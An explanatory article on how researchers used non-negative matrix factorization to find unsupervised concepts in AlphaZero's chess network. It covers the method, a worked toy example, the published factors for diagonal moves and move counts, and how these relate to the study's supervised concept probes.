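# Unsupervised concepts in AlphaZero found by non-negative matrix factorization

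## How AlphaZero's activations were split into factors

AlphaZero, a game-playing program DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) is a statistical method that approximates a large table of non-negative numbers as the product of two smaller non-negative tables. In the preprint *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov, Tomašev and colleagues (2021) applied NMF to the numbers that AlphaZero's neural network computes for a chess position. They hoped to see some of what the network had learned without guessing it first.

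Most of the paper uses human chess concepts chosen in advance and trains small models, called probes, to predict each concept from the network's activations. The paper notes that this approach can miss concepts that aren't on the list and biases the resulting picture of AlphaZero toward those that are. NMF is "unsupervised" in the sense that it needs no such list and receives only the table of activations, without any rules, piece positions or moves.

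### AlphaZero and its network

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that started from random play, given only the rules of chess, and reached a superhuman level within 24 hours. AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes in a position and returns a probability for each possible move, along with a value between −1 and 1 for the expected result of the game. The search follows many possible continuations, uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to, and revises the move probabilities accordingly. The network is trained to predict these revised probabilities and the final results of self-play games.

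*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the study, examined the network without its search. The move to which the network gives the highest probability is not necessarily the one AlphaZero would play with its search switched on. The factors also describe a single pass through the network, so they would not include a plan that emerges only when the search compares many continuations, except to the extent that training has already built the search's results into the network.

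The network's input is a stack of 8×8 planes. Twelve of them mark where each type of piece stands, and others encode the preceding positions and information such as castling rights. The encoding always takes the point of view of the player to move, so on Black's turn the board is upside down and mirrored compared with White's view. The study therefore usually describes what the network computes in terms of "player" and "opponent" rather than White and Black.

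The network passes its input through 20 successive blocks. Each block applies two convolutions, which compute new numbers for each square from the existing numbers on that square and its neighbours. Every block outputs 256 numbers, or activations, for each of the board's 8×8 squares, which makes 16,384 for one position. A channel consists of the numbers at the same index, from 1 to 256, on every square, so its 64 values form an 8×8 grid.

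### Where the activations come from

AlphaZero's network is a residual network, which means that each block adds something to its input instead of replacing it. A skip connection carries the input around the block, and the two routes meet in a sum. If $z^{l}$ stands for the activations after block $l$, and $f^{l}$ for the computation inside that block, the preprint gives the step as

$$z^{l} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z^{l-1} + f^{l}(z^{l-1})\big).$$

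ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. McGrath and colleagues factorized $z^{l}$, the values just after the two routes are added together. Researchers now often call this running sum the residual stream, a term mostly associated with language models.

Because each block adds its output to a running sum, the activations after block 18 still contain anything the first 17 blocks added that no later block removed. When NMF finds a pattern in block 18, the information is available at that depth, but a much earlier block may have computed it.

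The rectifier matters for a more basic reason too. NMF builds every entry of the original table by adding up non-negative contributions, so it cannot reproduce a negative entry. The residual stream of a typical language model takes both signs and would not qualify without some adjustment. AlphaZero's activations do qualify: the preprint puts them between 0 and 15. (It attributes the upper limit to "gradient clipping", which ordinarily means a cap on training updates. Only the lower limit matters to NMF.)

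The journal article by McGrath and colleagues gives the equation $z_{d+1} = z_d + f_d(z_d)$, with no rectifier around the sum, which taken by itself allows negative values. This is almost certainly a simplification and not a different network. The article refers readers to the preprint for details of the architecture, and DeepMind's earlier description of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor in Go, also puts a rectifier after the addition.

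The two versions differ mainly in how much detail they give. The journal's main text covers NMF in one paragraph and refers to an appendix for more. The equations and settings that follow come from the preprint.

### The factorization step by step

The network spreads its information over many activations at once, which makes it hard to interpret the 256 channels one at a time, as 256 small boards. For example, if a dozen channels rose together to mark an attacked square, but each also helped mark other things, no single channel would show attacked squares cleanly. NMF searches for groups of channels that tend to rise together in fixed proportions.

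For one position and one block, McGrath and colleagues flatten the 8×8×256 activations into a table with 64 rows, one for each square, and 256 columns, one for each channel. They do this for 10,000 randomly selected positions and stack the tables into a single table $\hat{Z}$ of 640,000 rows and 256 columns. They do not specify in their description of the method which games these positions came from, although they used ChessBase, a large archive of human games, for the probes.

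They then look for two smaller tables, $\Omega$ and $F$, whose product comes as close as possible to $\hat{Z}$:

$$\min_{F,\,\Omega}\ \big\lVert \hat{Z} - \Omega F \big\rVert^{2} \quad\text{subject to}\quad F \ge 0,\ \ \Omega \ge 0.$$

The quantity to minimize is the squared difference between the real and the approximated activation, summed over all entries. $F$ has 36 rows and 256 columns. Each row is a factor, a fixed recipe that gives an amount for every channel. $\Omega$ has 640,000 rows and 36 columns, and each of its rows holds the weights for one square in one position, that is, how much of each recipe goes into that square. Written out for square $s$ and channel $c$, the approximation is

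$$\hat{z}_{s,c} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{36} \omega_{s,k}\, f_{k,c}.$$

The factors are the rows of $F$, though the preprint mistakenly calls them the columns. The same sentence in the preprint gives the dimensions of $F$ as 36 by 256, so a column has only 36 entries and cannot be a pattern over 256 channels.

No formula gives the best $\Omega$ and $F$ in one step, but with one table fixed, finding the other is a least-squares problem with a non-negativity constraint, which computers solve reliably. The usual algorithms therefore alternate, improving one table and then the other until the error stops falling. McGrath and colleagues do not name the algorithm they used.

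Each of the 20 blocks has its own factorization into 36 factors, which gives 720 factors in all. The numbering within a block is arbitrary, so factor 22 of block 3 and factor 22 of block 18, both among the published examples, have no connection beyond the number.

The paper gives no reason for choosing 36 factors. Using more factors allows a closer fit but leaves more to look through. With 256 factors, each could be one of the original channels, which would reproduce the table perfectly without simplifying it.

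Once $F$ is in hand, the same factors can describe a position that was not among the 10,000. With $F$ held fixed, one solves for that position's weights alone:

$$\min_{\Omega}\ \big\lVert \hat{z} - \Omega F \big\rVert^{2} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Omega \ge 0,$$

where $\hat{z}$ is now the 64-row table of the new position. This breaks up into 64 independent problems, one per square, each with 36 unknown weights and 256 activations to match. The result is 64 × 36 = 2,304 weights in place of 16,384 activations, about a seventh as many. The factors themselves take up another 9,216 numbers, but all positions share those.

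### From weights to pictures

Each column of a position's $\Omega$ holds one factor's weights for the 64 squares. McGrath and colleagues reshape the column into an 8×8 grid and lay it over the chess position, with darker squares for larger weights, to make the factor's weight map for that position. They put the maps of all 720 factors online for 50 randomly selected positions, 36,000 maps in total.

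NMF has no information about the geometry of the board. Its input doesn't indicate that e4 is next to e5, or even that two rows belong to the same position, and shuffling the 640,000 rows before the factorization would not change the best-fitting factors. So when a weight map shows, for example, a diagonal line of dark squares running out from a bishop, the line must come from the activations, not from a bias in the method towards lines or smooth regions. This strength of the approach is easy to miss because the finished maps look so much like chess diagrams.

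Laying a factor's weights over the board makes sense only if the activations stored at a square relate to that square and its surroundings, which the preprint calls a strong assumption. The architecture encourages this correspondence, because every block keeps the shape of the board and the skip connections add the numbers for each square to the numbers for the same square. But nothing enforces it. After enough convolutions, information from anywhere on the board can reach any square, so the activations at a corner square could in principle encode a fact about the whole position. A weight map of a factor that captured this fact would show a dark patch on the corner, and anyone who took the patch to be about the pieces there would be misled.

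The shading also has no absolute scale, because doubling a factor and halving all its weights leaves their product unchanged. Readers can therefore compare the darkness of squares across maps of the same factor, but not across maps of different factors.

### An example with three squares

A toy case with four channels and two factors shows the arithmetic. Let the factors be

$$f_1 = (2, 0, 1, 0), \qquad f_2 = (0, 1, 0, 3).$$

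The first factor, $f_1 = (2,0,1,0)$, combines channels 1 and 3 in the ratio 2 to 1. The second, $f_2 = (0,1,0,3)$, combines channels 2 and 4 in the ratio 1 to 3. In this example, three squares, A, B and C, contain different amounts of the two factors. Square B has a weight of 2 on $f_1$ and 1 on $f_2$, so its activations are $2 \times (2,0,1,0) + (0,1,0,3) = (4,1,2,3)$.

| Square | Weight on $f_1$ | Weight on $f_2$ | Activations |
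|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | (2, 1, 1, 3) |
| B | 2 | 1 | (4, 1, 2, 3) |
| C | 1 | 2 | (2, 2, 1, 6) |

NMF works in reverse, starting from the right-hand column alone and searching for factors and weights that reproduce it. The pair above is one exact solution, though other non-negative pairs would also fit these three squares. The weight map of $f_1$ would show B darker than A and C, and the weight map of $f_2$ would show C as the dark square.

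With so few squares, the weights and factors together have 14 entries, more than the 12 in the table of activations. Factorization reduces the number of entries when many squares share the same factors. For AlphaZero, it reduces about 164 million activations per block to about 23 million weights plus the 9,216 numbers in $F$.

The same toy table also shows what the ban on negative numbers is good for. Replace the two factors by

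$$g_1 = (2, 1, 1, 3), \qquad g_2 = (2, -1, 1, -3),$$

which are the sum and the difference of the original pair. These fit the data just as perfectly. Square A is $g_1$ alone, B is $1.5\,g_1 + 0.5\,g_2$, and C is $1.5\,g_1 - 0.5\,g_2$. But the weights have become much harder to read. Square A has a weight of zero on $g_2$, and yet both of the original patterns are present there in full; they merely balance. The value 1 in channel 2 of square B is now what remains after subtracting 0.5 from 1.5. To say what is on a square, one has to work through the cancellations.

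Principal component analysis, the most common method for compressing a table, usually produces signed components like these, but NMF does not allow them. In NMF, a weight of zero means that the factor contributes nothing to the square, a larger weight means that it contributes more, and no factor can cancel what another has added. A person can therefore look at one map at a time, which helps considerably when there are 36 for every position and block.

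For any given number of components, singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis that allows negative values, achieves the smallest possible squared error. NMF can at best match it. The reason to accept a somewhat looser fit is that NMF's parts are easier to inspect. They still may not mean anything to a chess player, because the objective measures only how closely the factors reconstruct the activations. If a factor resembles a chess idea, that is a finding about the network. The factorization may still have worked as intended when a factor resembles nothing familiar.

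### Earlier uses of the method

For NMF, McGrath and colleagues cite a 1999 *Nature* paper by Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung, *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*. Lee and Seung applied NMF to photographs of faces and obtained components that looked like noses, mouths and eyes, whereas principal component analysis gave components that resembled whole faces, with positive and negative regions. Much of NMF's reputation for finding "parts" comes from that comparison.

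Chris Olah and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). They used NMF to condense the hundreds of channels in a layer of an image classifier into a few groups, which they could display as coloured regions over the photograph. Jacob Hilton and colleagues did something similar in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) with an agent that had learned by trial and error to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. McGrath and colleagues cite both papers as precedents and call their own use of NMF a first step toward finding concepts without supervision.

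The mathematics is nearly the same for chess as in the earlier work on images, with the squares of a board replacing locations in a picture. The results are harder to interpret, though. When a factor in an image classifier is active over a dog's ear, anyone can see what it might be responding to. Explaining a dark patch on an empty square of a chessboard requires a hypothesis about which pieces could move there, which side they belong to, and whether the move would be any good.

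## What the published factors show

McGrath and colleagues chose four of the 720 factors to illustrate in the preprint. They overlaid each factor's weight map on a chess position and gave their interpretation of the pattern in a short caption.

| Block | Factor | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | "Development of diagonal moves for player" |
| 3 | 22 | "Fully developed diagonal moves for opponent" |
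| 3 | 11 | "Count of opponent's potential piece moves" |
| 18 | 22 | "Potential good squares to move to?" |

The question mark in the last caption is in the original paper. Three of the four examples come from the first three blocks, where the patterns are easiest to explain.

### Diagonal moves

Bishops and queens can move diagonally over any number of empty squares. Factor 26 of block 1 marks squares that the player's pieces could reach by such moves, but only towards the upper right of the board and up to three squares away. Factor 22 of block 3 shows the opponent's diagonal moves at full length. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network needs several blocks to compute where a piece can move.

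The two maps are not ideal for showing development, because one is about the player and the other is about the opponent. Maps of the player's diagonal moves in blocks 1, 2 and 3 would have shown it more clearly. But the structure of the network is a separate reason to expect the same result.

### Why a long move takes several blocks

Each 3×3 convolution uses only a square and its immediate neighbours, so it can carry information just one square. Silver, Hubert and colleagues used this design for both Go and chess in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), but they note that it suits Go better, because Go's rules depend on adjacent points, while a queen in chess can cross the board in one move.

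The one-sided pattern in block 1 could arise if the network finds bishop moves one square at a time, in a single direction. For example, if a white bishop is on c1 and the diagonal from d2 to h6 is open, the first convolution could mark d2 because there is a bishop on the adjacent square to the lower left. The second could mark e3 because d2 is marked and empty, the third could mark f4 in the same way, and two more would complete the diagonal. If a pawn stood on e3, the marks would stop there. This rule checks only the square to the lower left, so it finds only moves towards the upper right, and the other three directions would need separate rules. The network may use a different method.

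McGrath and colleagues do not work out how far the information can get by each block, but the arithmetic is short. The network begins with a single convolution, and each residual block then adds two more. After $n$ residual blocks, the activations at a square can therefore depend on pieces up to

$$r(n) = 1 + 2n$$

squares away in any direction.

| Stage | Convolutions so far | Reach in squares |
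|---|---|---|
| Entry convolution | 1 | 1 |
| Residual block 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Residual block 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Residual block 3 | 7 | 7 |

By the formula, block 1 could show at most three squares of a diagonal move. The longest diagonal move, for example a bishop's from a1 to h8, covers seven squares, and block 3 is the first that could show it in full. Both results agree with the captions. The formula gives only an upper limit, and a network could use more blocks than it needs, but AlphaZero's seems to compute diagonal moves about as early as its structure permits.

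This agreement depends on what "block 1" means, and the preprint is inconsistent about it. Its network diagram labels the entry convolution "layer 1" and the first residual block "layer 2", ending with residual block 19 as layer 20, so only 19 of the 20 layers are residual blocks with two convolutions each. Shawul's computer-chess forum post *A0 policy head ambiguity* quotes the original description of AlphaZero, which also has one convolutional layer followed by 19 residual blocks. If the captions used the diagram's layer numbers, block 1 would be the entry convolution, which reaches only one square and could not show a three-square move. Block 1 must therefore be the first residual block. A later study of AlphaZero, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also numbers layers by residual block.

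The total of 720 factors still has to be explained, since it requires 20 stages, not 19. Numbering the stages from 0, with the entry convolution as stage 0, would reconcile everything, though McGrath and colleagues don't say they did this. The caption for block 3 is much weaker evidence about the numbering. Under the diagram's numbering, block 3 would have a reach of five squares, but diagonal moves of six or seven squares are rare, so a map cut off at five would look complete in most positions.

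### Counting the opponent's pieces

Factor 11 of block 3 is more complex. McGrath and colleagues interpret it as a count of how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, with darker squares showing higher counts. A complete count must include pieces anywhere on the board, so it too could not appear before the third residual block.

They suggest that such a count would help the network calculate exchanges. An exchange is a series of alternating captures on one square. A player whose knight captures a pawn protected by two opposing pieces will probably lose the knight. Whether the exchange is worth starting depends on how many pieces each side can bring to the square and what those pieces are worth.

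The caption leaves open whether the factor counts possible moves to each square or the pieces that guard it. Before the knight captures, the opponent's two pieces cannot move to the pawn's square, because their own pawn occupies it. A strict count of possible moves would be zero there, even though the player needs to know how many pieces defend the square. A count of the pieces guarding each square, whoever occupies it, would be more useful for exchanges. Pawns raise a similar problem because they move straight ahead but capture diagonally. The two counts agree on most empty squares, so it would be easy to confuse them after looking at only a few maps.

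The maps show where pieces can go. A bishop's diagonal appears in them whether or not there is anything on it to attack. McGrath and colleagues also describe the maps as showing the development of "threats", but chess players normally use that word more narrowly, for a move that would win something unless the other side responds.

The maps also differ from the "threats" and "mobility" scores of Stockfish 8, the conventional chess engine that supplied many of the concepts for the probes. Each score compares the two sides and sums up the whole position in a single number, while a weight map describes one kind of move for one side, square by square. Two positions could therefore have the same mobility score and completely different maps.

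### A possible map of good moves

The fourth example, factor 22 of block 18, appears to show moves for the current player, with darker squares for better moves. In the position that McGrath and colleagues discuss, one dark square is d2, where the opponent's queen is hanging, meaning that the current player can capture it without losing anything in return. This is usually an excellent move because the queen is the most valuable piece a player can capture.

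McGrath and colleagues' question mark seems right, because this example fits other readings equally well. The factor might mark valuable pieces that are open to attack, or any capture that wins material, and a hanging queen would be dark in each case. An example with a strong quiet move to an empty square would help to separate these possibilities. They also do not say how they judged which moves were better, such as whether they compared the shading with the network's move probabilities.

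They add that the factor may be involved in selecting moves. Its late position in the network fits that idea, but the last steps of the computation make a direct role doubtful. The policy head, which outputs move probabilities, organises moves by the square a piece leaves. For each square it scores 73 possible moves, such as "three squares to the upper right". According to the preprint's diagram, it does so with 1×1 convolutions, which cannot carry information from one square to another. The factor marks the squares where pieces would arrive, so these convolutions could not carry its information to the squares the pieces leave.

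If a rook could capture the queen on d2 from six squares away, the policy head would need information about the queen at the rook's square to give that capture a high probability. Only one or two residual blocks remain after block 18, depending on the numbering, and these can carry information at most four squares. The information must therefore have reached the rook's square in some other way. The factor may still record good moves, and it could affect the network's estimate of the game's result, since the value head combines all 64 squares. But the policy head can't be selecting long moves from that record.

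### What single activations respond to

NMF looks for patterns across many channels. McGrath and colleagues also tried a second unsupervised method, which examines one activation at a time and asks which pieces on which squares tend to be present when it is high. For an activation $z$ and an input $x$, they calculated the covariance

$$\mathrm{cov}(z, x) = \mathbb{E}[z\,x] - \mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[x],$$

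where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. The input $x$ is 1 if a particular type of piece stands on a particular square and 0 otherwise. They preferred this to the more common gradient methods, which measure the effect of a tiny change in the input, because a chessboard has no such thing as a slightly present bishop.

If the piece is on the square in a fraction $p$ of positions, the formula simplifies to

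$$\mathrm{cov}(z, x) = p(1-p)\,\big(\bar z_{\text{present}} - \bar z_{\text{absent}}\big),$$

the difference between the average activation with the piece and without it, scaled by how often the piece is there. Say that a piece raises an activation by 2 on average. The covariance is 0.5 if the piece is there half the time, but only about 0.02 if it is there in one position out of a hundred. The resulting pictures, in which pieces with a higher covariance look more solid, therefore favour common placements. They also leave out negative values, so they cannot show that an activation responds to an empty square.

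For their illustrations, McGrath and colleagues used activations at e4, a central square. In layer 1, which here means the entry convolution, an activation depends only on its own square and the adjacent ones, so most of the visible pieces are on e4 or next to it. One exception is an activation that responds to a particular trio of pieces on d3, e3 and f3 with the squares in front of them empty. Its picture also shows rooks on a1 and a8, although those squares cannot affect it. The trio occurs mostly in certain openings, when the rooks have usually not moved yet, so the rooks appear only because their positions correlate with the trio in the games.

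A few first-layer activations are more informative about the move maps. Some respond to either a bishop or a queen on a given square, the two pieces that move diagonally over long distances. Others respond to either a rook or a queen, the two that move long distances along ranks and files. McGrath and colleagues call these activations detectors of move types and show the first five they found at e4, one of which combines a diagonal mover on d5 with a straight-line mover on e3. At this depth, the network has no information yet about whether the line beyond the neighbouring square is open, so the activations identify the kind of piece and not an available move. Still, sorting pieces by how they move is a sensible first step towards a map of diagonal moves, which appears one block later. This is probably the preprint's best support for the reading of factor 26, since it comes from a different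 method.

The same method shows that a channel's meaning can change between layers, which is a good reason to factorize each block separately. At e4, channel 10 responds to opposing central pawns in both layer 1 and layer 20. Channel 8 responds first to an opposing bishop in the centre, later to an opposing pawn on e4, and finally to a knight on c3, which attacks e4. Both channels' activations remain related to e4, which is an assumption behind the weight maps, but two channels on one square are weak evidence that this holds for the whole board.

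### The factors that remain unexplained

McGrath and colleagues say that most of the factors in the later layers remain unexplained. They do not say how many they could interpret, so the four examples they chose to publish, about half a percent of the total, do not show how often interpretation succeeds. They report that their interpretations of the four factors hold in most of the 50 randomly selected positions in the online collection, but they give no figure for any of the factors.

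Anyone can view the collection and try to interpret the other 716, but they can't make maps for their own positions. That would require the network's activations, and McGrath and colleagues write that sharing the network weights would be technically infeasible.

They suggest three reasons why a factor might be unreadable. One is that 36 is the wrong number of factors. With too few, NMF has to merge unrelated patterns, and with too many it may split one pattern into several. They used 36 at every depth, even though a late block can hold the results of many earlier computations as well as its own.

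Another possibility is that the activations at a square no longer describe that square. By the calculation above, from the third residual block on, the network can store information about any square at any other, so this alignment could break down over the 16 blocks that follow.

The last is that a factor may represent something too complex to understand without reference to earlier layers. For instance, a factor that marked squares where the player has more attackers than the opponent has defenders might look like random spots to someone who saw only its map. It could be easy to recognise alongside maps of the attackers and defenders. McGrath and colleagues consider it an important priority to develop methods for tracing late factors back to early ones.

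Thomas McGrath described the work to ChessBase, the chess software company, as "an interesting puzzle" because the meaning of a factor is sometimes not obvious but can become clear with some thought. He added that there were "loads of factors we don't understand yet" and that the researchers did not know how the factors related to one another. In an online discussion of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, one of its authors wrote that the paper had not really done much interpretability and had mainly studied whether it should be possible in principle.

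A commenter in the same discussion doubted that all of the network's knowledge could be put into human terms, and compared it to endgame databases, which store the perfect move for every position with only a few pieces left. Some of those moves have no explanation except that they work. The comparison goes too far, because AlphaZero's network has to handle positions it has never seen and so must rely on regularities of some kind. But chess players may not have names for those regularities, and they may not form a recognizable pattern on a map of the 64 squares.

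## How the factors relate to the supervised concept probes

The probes, which take up most of the study, work in the opposite direction from NMF. McGrath and colleagues start with a chess idea and look for it in the activations. This provides another way to examine the moves, threats and good squares that seem to appear in the weight maps.

### How the probes work

In this part of the study, a concept is any function that takes a position and returns a number. The simplest concepts return 1 or 0, depending on, for example, whether the player is in check or has both bishops. Others return a count or a score. McGrath and colleagues used 116 concepts they programmed themselves, along with the Stockfish 8 scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats and other features.

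The data for the supervised probes came from 100,000 games picked at random from the ChessBase archive. The concepts and the network's activations were calculated for every position, and duplicates were removed. For each concept with a continuous range of values, the probes had 100,000 positions for training and another 30,000 for testing. The data for yes-or-no concepts was balanced so that half the answers were yes, which left as few as 50,363 training positions for one rare concept.

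A probe multiplies each of a block's 16,384 activations by a weight and adds up the results:

$$g(z) = b + \sum_{s=1}^{64}\sum_{c=1}^{256} w_{s,c}\, z_{s,c}.$$

Here $z_{s,c}$ is the activation of channel $c$ on square $s$. For yes-or-no concepts, a logistic function turns the sum into a probability. If $y_n$ is the true value of a continuous concept in position $n$, training looks for the weights that minimize

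$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(g(z_n)-y_n\big)^2 + \lambda\Big(|b| + \sum_{s,c}|w_{s,c}|\Big).$$

The second term is an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute value of each weight. It pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the trained probe uses only a small part of the activations. The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, was chosen using a separate set of positions.

For continuous concepts, the score on the test positions is

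$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (y_n - g(z_n))^2}{\sum_n (y_n - \bar y)^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues rescale the share of correct answers so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" trains a separate probe for every concept at every block, and repeats this for many checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training). For each concept, it plots the probes' scores against network depth and training time in a "what-when-where plot".

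Two edges of each plot serve as controls. At depth zero, the probe has only the raw input, so a high score there means the concept can be predicted without any computation by the network. At training step zero, the network has random weights, but some concepts might still be easy to predict from the thousands of numbers it computes from the input. When a score is well above the scores at both edges, the improvement must come from what the network learned.

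As a third control, McGrath and colleagues trained probes to predict random numbers, and these scored zero everywhere. This is a weaker check, because even a probe that had memorized the training set could not predict random numbers for positions it had not seen.

### What the probes could predict

Stockfish's total score, its overall evaluation of a position, was surprisingly easy to predict. After ten blocks, the probes reached an $r^2$ above 0.75 in networks trained for at least 64,000 of the full run's million steps. Before 16,000 steps, they could predict very little of the score. Predictions of many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps. A second training run from a different random start gave similar plots.

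Probes could accurately predict whether the player can capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move, but they did fairly poorly on Stockfish's general threats score. In well-trained networks, accuracy for that score peaked at an early block and then dropped sharply.

For most concepts, accuracy rose quickly through the early blocks and levelled off after about block 10. Accuracy for the mate threat concept kept rising throughout the network. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead without the search.

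McGrath and colleagues also examined the worst errors of the total-score probe at block 10, the top 0.05%, or about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. They attribute this to Stockfish's search, which follows a series of captures further before it relies on the evaluation, so the evaluation can ignore an imminent capture. AlphaZero's search has no such rule, so its network needs to take the capture into account.

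Here the probe revealed something other than the concept it was trained to predict. The result resembles factor 22 of block 18, whose map has a dark square where the opponent's queen is hanging. But the probe and the factor come from different blocks, and McGrath and colleagues do not report whether the two rely on the same channels.

### How the two methods differ

| | Probes | NMF |
|---|---|---|
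| Labels | A concept value for every training position | None |
| Result for one position | One number per concept | A map of 64 squares per factor |
| Treatment of the board | Separate weights for each square | One channel pattern shared by all squares |
| Evaluation | Score on unseen positions | Judged by eye |
| Controls | Raw input, untrained network, random targets | None reported |
| Stage of training | Many checkpoints | Finished network only |

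Chess is unusually well suited to probes because programmers have spent decades turning its ideas into code. *[Linkpost] Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises the concern that probing will be hard to extend to fuzzier subjects, where nobody can reliably write code to detect the concepts. NMF can find factors without such code, but someone still has to work out what they mean.

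Probes make it much easier to follow a concept through the network because the target stays the same at every depth. Scores at blocks 3 and 13, for example, can be compared. With NMF, a person has to decide whether a factor in one block corresponds to a factor in another.

### What a sparse probe can miss

The two methods can give different results because they treat the board differently. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a channel that indicates when the player can capture the opponent's queen. The queen could be on any square, so a probe would have to use that channel on all 64 squares to detect every case. The L1 penalty discourages this, so the probe may use the channel on only some of them.

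A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose that the channel is 1 on the square of a queen that the player can capture and 0 everywhere else, and that the opponent has only one queen. Let $p_s$ be the share of positions in which this happens on square $s$. If we leave out the constant $b$ and use the squared error, square $s$ contributes $p_s(1-w_s)^2 + \lambda |w_s|$ to the quantity that training minimizes. The best weight is therefore

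$$w_s = \max\!\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{\lambda}{2p_s}\Big).$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the largest value McGrath and colleagues tried for continuous concepts, a square that holds a capturable queen in 2% of positions gets a weight of 0.75, and one that holds a capturable queen in 0.5% of positions or fewer gets a weight of zero. The probe would miss every capturable queen on the rarer squares, even though the channel marks them perfectly. An NMF factor applies the same channel pattern to every square, so it could mark the queen on any of them.

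The real queen-capture probe scored well, so it cannot have missed too many cases. But one result in the preprint shows that the penalty does make probes miss information that is present. The difference in material between the two sides, using simple piece counts, is an exact weighted sum of the raw input, so a linear probe without a penalty could calculate it perfectly from that input. The sparse probes could predict it only after training, and their accuracy increased with depth.

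McGrath and colleagues conclude that the trained network gathers the material difference into fewer activations, where a sparse probe can find it. A rising score may therefore reflect the network collecting information that was already there, rather than computing it for the first time. Concepts involving pawns were among the hardest to predict, and the preprint suggests a similar reason, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

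### Moves and threats

McGrath and colleagues draw one direct link between the factors and the probes. Threats depend on possible moves, so the gradual development of the move maps would partly explain why the probes for threats improve gradually over the first few blocks.

Distance can explain only part of the improvement, because it stops being a limit after the third residual block. The network may also need more blocks to compare attackers with defenders, for instance. Some of the improvement could also come from gathering existing information into fewer activations, as with material.

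The factors also help interpret the probes' low accuracy for Stockfish's threats score. Taken alone, this result might suggest that AlphaZero computes few threats. The preprint offers two other explanations: AlphaZero may value threats differently from Stockfish, or it may spread the information over too many activations for a sparse probe to capture.

Stockfish's source code assigns specific values to threats. Debian distributes the code for Stockfish 12, whose numbers may differ from those in Stockfish 8. In the middlegame, it gives 89 points for a knight or bishop threatening a rook, 5 for one threatening a pawn, and 173 for a threat by a safe pawn. AlphaZero had no reason to learn these particular values.

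But a difference in values alone would not make a probe fail. If AlphaZero's activations recorded each type of threat separately, a probe could learn weights that combine them using Stockfish's values. It would have trouble if the network had already merged the types, or if reading all of them on all 64 squares incurred too large a penalty. The high accuracy for queen captures and mate threats shows that the network represents some specific threats, which suggests that the penalty is at least part of the problem.

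The weight maps fit this explanation. They seem to show that by block 3 the network has spread information across the board about which squares the pieces can reach, and threats depend on this information. The queen-capture probe is still better evidence that the network computes threats, because the probe has a measured score and a map of possible moves does not show which moves would win anything.

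NMF might also help explain why accuracy for the threats score drops in later blocks. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses the information and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. If the map of the opponent's diagonal moves from block 3 had a close match in block 15, the network would have kept at least that part of the information. The online collection has maps for both blocks, but the paper does not report such a comparison.

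### From a count of moves to mobility

Factor 11 of block 3, which McGrath and colleagues interpret as a count of the opponent's pieces that can move to each square, has an obvious relative among the probes' concepts. Stockfish's mobility score measures how freely the pieces can move. If $n_s$ is the number of opposing pieces that can move to square $s$, and $m_p$ is the number of squares that piece $p$ can move to, then

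$$\sum_{s=1}^{64} n_s = \sum_{p} m_p.$$

Both sides count the same pairs of pieces and destinations. For example, if the opponent has a rook that can reach ten squares and a knight that can reach four, the total is 14, even if both pieces can reach one of the same squares. Adding up the factor's weights over the board should therefore give a rough measure of how many moves the opponent has, if the interpretation is correct and the weights are proportional to the counts.

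This is part of mobility, but it differs from Stockfish's mobility score. In Debian's copy of Stockfish 12, that score counts only squares that knights, bishops, rooks and queens attack, and it leaves out some of those squares, such as ones that enemy pawns control. The concept also compares the two sides, so the opponent's total could supply only half of it.

Stockfish also looks up a separate bonus for each piece, and the bonus rises unevenly with the number of eligible squares the piece attacks. In the middlegame, a knight gets −62 points for no squares, 3 for four and 33 for eight. Two knights with four squares each therefore score 6 points together, while one with eight and one with none score −29. The counts add up to eight in both cases, so the score can't be calculated from the total alone.

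The map contains more than the total, but it does not record which piece can make which move. The network would need that information from elsewhere to reproduce Stockfish's score. A probe would also have to add up information from the whole board, which the L1 penalty discourages, so it could score only moderately on mobility even if the map of moves is very good.

### The later blocks

The journal article interprets the levelling-off in probe accuracy after about block 10 as a sign that the network has finished computing most of the chosen concepts by then. The later blocks might be selecting moves or computing things other than these concepts. This is plausible, because the skip connections would keep a probe's accuracy steady if the later blocks left earlier results unchanged.

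Most of the NMF factors in the last ten blocks remain unexplained too, although NMF seems well suited to these blocks because it needs no list of concepts chosen in advance. McGrath and colleagues present only one of the 360 factors there as an example, the possible map of good moves. One example is too little to show whether these blocks mainly select moves.

### Do the factors support the probe results?

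The journal article concludes that the NMF results "further supported" the idea that the network encodes human-understandable concepts. This is reasonable as a general statement, because a method given no information about chess produced patterns that look like the moves of chess pieces, and the probes had already given reason to expect such patterns.

The evidence from the factors is much weaker as support for any particular probe result. McGrath and colleagues report no numerical match between any factor and any concept. They could have looked for one by calculating the weight maps for the 30,000 test positions, adding up factor 11 over each board, and measuring how well the totals predicted Stockfish's mobility score or the actual number of the opponent's moves. They could have compared the other factors with all their concepts in the same way.

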